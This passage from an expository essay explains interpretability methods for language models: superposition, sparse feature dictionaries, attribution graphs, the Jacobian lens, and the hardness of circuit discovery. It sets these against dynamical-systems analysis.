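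The most serious obstacle is that transformers lack structure that can be drawn. Unless the analyst adds assumptions, the layers provide no fixed points or boundaries that could summarise the trajectories. Fernando and Guitchounts found that most passages follow a consistent path in a two-dimensional plot, but the model's answers depend on how passages differ from one another, and a shared path doesn't show those differences.

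### Features in place of neurons

Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

Two neurons can illustrate superposition by representing three concepts as directions in the plane, 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the activity is (1, 0). This matches the first direction at 1 and each of the others at −0.5, so an analyst who ignores negative matches identifies the concept correctly. Neither neuron stands for a concept on its own. If the first two concepts are both present, each matches at only 0.5, and the readings become unreliable. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once.

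Sparse dictionary methods use this idea in reverse. A program learns a large set of directions and approximates each activity pattern as a sum of only a few of them. Training penalises the approximation error and the number of directions used. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction most strongly and label it, for example as "Texas". If the labels are right, features are internal states that stand for things in the world. Beer found no such states in his agent.

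Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used such features to build a substitute for the MLPs of two Anthropic models, a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and adds to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. The largest dictionaries had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku, so the substitute doesn't reduce the total number of variables. It does leave fewer to analyze for each token, because on average only 88 features were active in the small model and 235 in Haiku.

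The substitute matches the original's outputs and internal activity moderately well. With features in place of its MLPs, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. The normalised error in reproducing MLP outputs was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

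### A graph for one prompt

An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at one token after one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which specify how much each token draws on each earlier one.
2. They replace the MLPs with features and add an error term wherever the features do not reproduce the original output.
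3. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
4. They draw an arrow for each contribution and remove the features that have little influence on the answer.

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.2 from a "Texas" feature, 0.9 from a "capital" feature and −0.3 from an error term. These three contributions, each drawn as an arrow, add up to its total input of 1.8.

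*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains a real example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". There is also a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same type of evidence as Beer's cut connection.

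Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the analyst must decide how much to discard. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report how a completeness score changes with graph size. The score measures how much of the input to the most influential nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error terms or discarded nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
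|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

In intervention tests, the method was more reliable for single steps than for long chains. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The same disturbance had similar effects on the substitute and the original one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

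In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, using their own judgement of what counts as insight. Even in those cases, they wrote, their findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues give several reasons why attribution graphs sometimes fail, and fixed attention patterns are among the most important. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer but does not show why attention picked out that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Error terms can also make up much of a graph. When a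 request to write malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace how the model came to refuse.

An attribution graph, like a frozen-input portrait, holds fixed something that varies in use and is exact only for that setting. Ameisen and colleagues compare their substitute model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The graph follows only one trajectory, whereas the portrait covers every state in which the network might start. But the graph avoids the lag that made Beer's portraits incomplete. Each new token needs its own graph, so explaining a 200-token answer takes 200 graphs.

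### Averaging over prompts

Ameisen and colleagues also examined prompt-independent connections between features. These would be a closer counterpart to a bifurcation diagram because they would cover many inputs at once. The researchers found most of these connections hard to interpret, partly because the attention patterns that carry much of the influence differ between prompts.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduce the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculate the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at that layer, which measures how a small change there would alter the final stream. They average this Jacobian over token positions and 1,000 prompts, so that it doesn't depend on a single prompt, then combine it with the matrix that scores the vocabulary. This gives each word in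 the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. A small push in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word now or later.

The analysis of fixed points also used Jacobians, but kept one for each fixed point. An average is easier to use but loses more information. If a direction promotes a word in half of the prompts and suppresses it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero. Gurnee and colleagues average because they want to find what the model could output in many contexts, not what it happens to output in one.

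Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at a time. Sums of so few directions make up what they call the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activity at any layer. In one experiment, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

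They then tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activity. For each concept, they recorded the typical activity it evokes and split it into a part inside the J-space, with 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside, with about 93%. They scaled both parts to the same strength and used each to swap one concept for another. Swaps using the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. When they stopped the outside part from affecting the J-space at later layers, its effect fell to zero. As in Hawes and Nolan's navigating agents, a small share of the variance can control much of the behaviour.

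This is a strong result about what the model can report, since each part of a concept had the same chance to change the answer, but it covers much less of the model's other work. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but had difficulty with more complex reasoning. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to name, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues borrow the term "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness in which recurrent loops in the brain broadcast information. They point out that a transformer broadcasts within one pass, without such loops.

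### How hard is it to find a circuit?

A circuit is a part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves how hard it is to find several types of circuit in an MLP. One type is a sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when the other neurons are removed.

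Deciding whether a sufficient circuit of a given size exists for one input is NP-complete. Deciding whether one exists that works for every input belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. The problem stays hard even if the network has few layers. No fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size, unless widely held assumptions in computer science are wrong. It is also hard to determine which neurons to remove to change an answer, or which to copy from one run into another.

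Their study also identifies useful questions that are easy to answer. One is how to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. If neurons are removed in a fixed order, the output is right at the start and wrong once all are gone (otherwise the question is trivial), so at some point removing one more neuron turns a right output into a wrong one. By repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining stretch, a program can find such a neuron among a million in about 20 tests. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit, though many of them may do nothing useful.

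Adolfi and colleagues think that popular search methods, which remove components one at a time when doing so changes little, work because they find circuits of this type. This would also explain why a circuit can look right on the test data but fail on other inputs, since matching every input is a harder problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds that different ways of analysing the same behaviour can yield distinct circuits, so a circuit found by one method may not be the only explanation.

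Like the hardness results on fixed points, these proofs concern the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have circuits that are easy to find, but think the available evidence suggests otherwise. They also leave open whether the hard problems would become manageable with looser standards for matching the output, or with questions about units larger than neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which the worst-case results do not rule out for suitably chosen questions.

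The theorems apply to transformers when researchers look for circuits among MLP neurons. They do not directly cover attribution graphs, but finding the smallest set of features that reproduces an answer is probably hard there too, because the substitute model is a very large network of features with thresholds once the attention patterns are fixed. Ameisen and colleagues do not look for the smallest set. They rank features by influence, which takes a single matrix calculation, and keep the highest-ranked ones.

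### Do features avoid the scaling problem or move it?

The argument that these graphs avoid the problem starts with their sparsity. The work of reading a graph depends on the number of active features, a few hundred per token, and hardly at all on the size of the state space. No step requires listing all fixed points or mapping basins. Larger dictionaries take more computing time, but they reproduced the models better and gave features that were easier to interpret. Researchers can also check the substitute's predictions on the original model, as they did with Texas and California.

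Feature dictionaries may only move the obstacle, because they are so large. Thirty million features form about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs, and explaining attention would require working with pairs, because attention depends on the match between a feature at one token and a feature at another. Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. They grouped related features by hand to work around this, which is slow and probably loses information. Fernando and Guitchounts object from a dynamical-systems perspective that lists of concepts leave many questions about how models compute unanswered. They define understanding roughly as the ability to predict how a change to the input or the model would affect the output in a wide range of cases, and a graph for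 one prompt falls well short of that.

The second case seems stronger for whole models and the first for single questions. With features, researchers can explain a behavior without first describing the whole state space, which is a substantial gain over the phase portrait. The difficulty returns when they want an explanation that holds for all prompts, since there are far too many to trace one by one.

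The addition of small numbers is an exception, because Ameisen and colleagues could run Haiku on every problem in a limited range, just as Phattanasri and colleagues could draw a portrait for each of the feeding circuit's five inputs. Ameisen and colleagues found connections that held across prompts. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promote answers ending in 5. But when they had labelled the same features from sample texts alone, they made numerous mistakes, such as confusing one of these addition features with a feature of the answer. For most of what a language model does, nobody can list every input, and analysts have only labels from sample texts.
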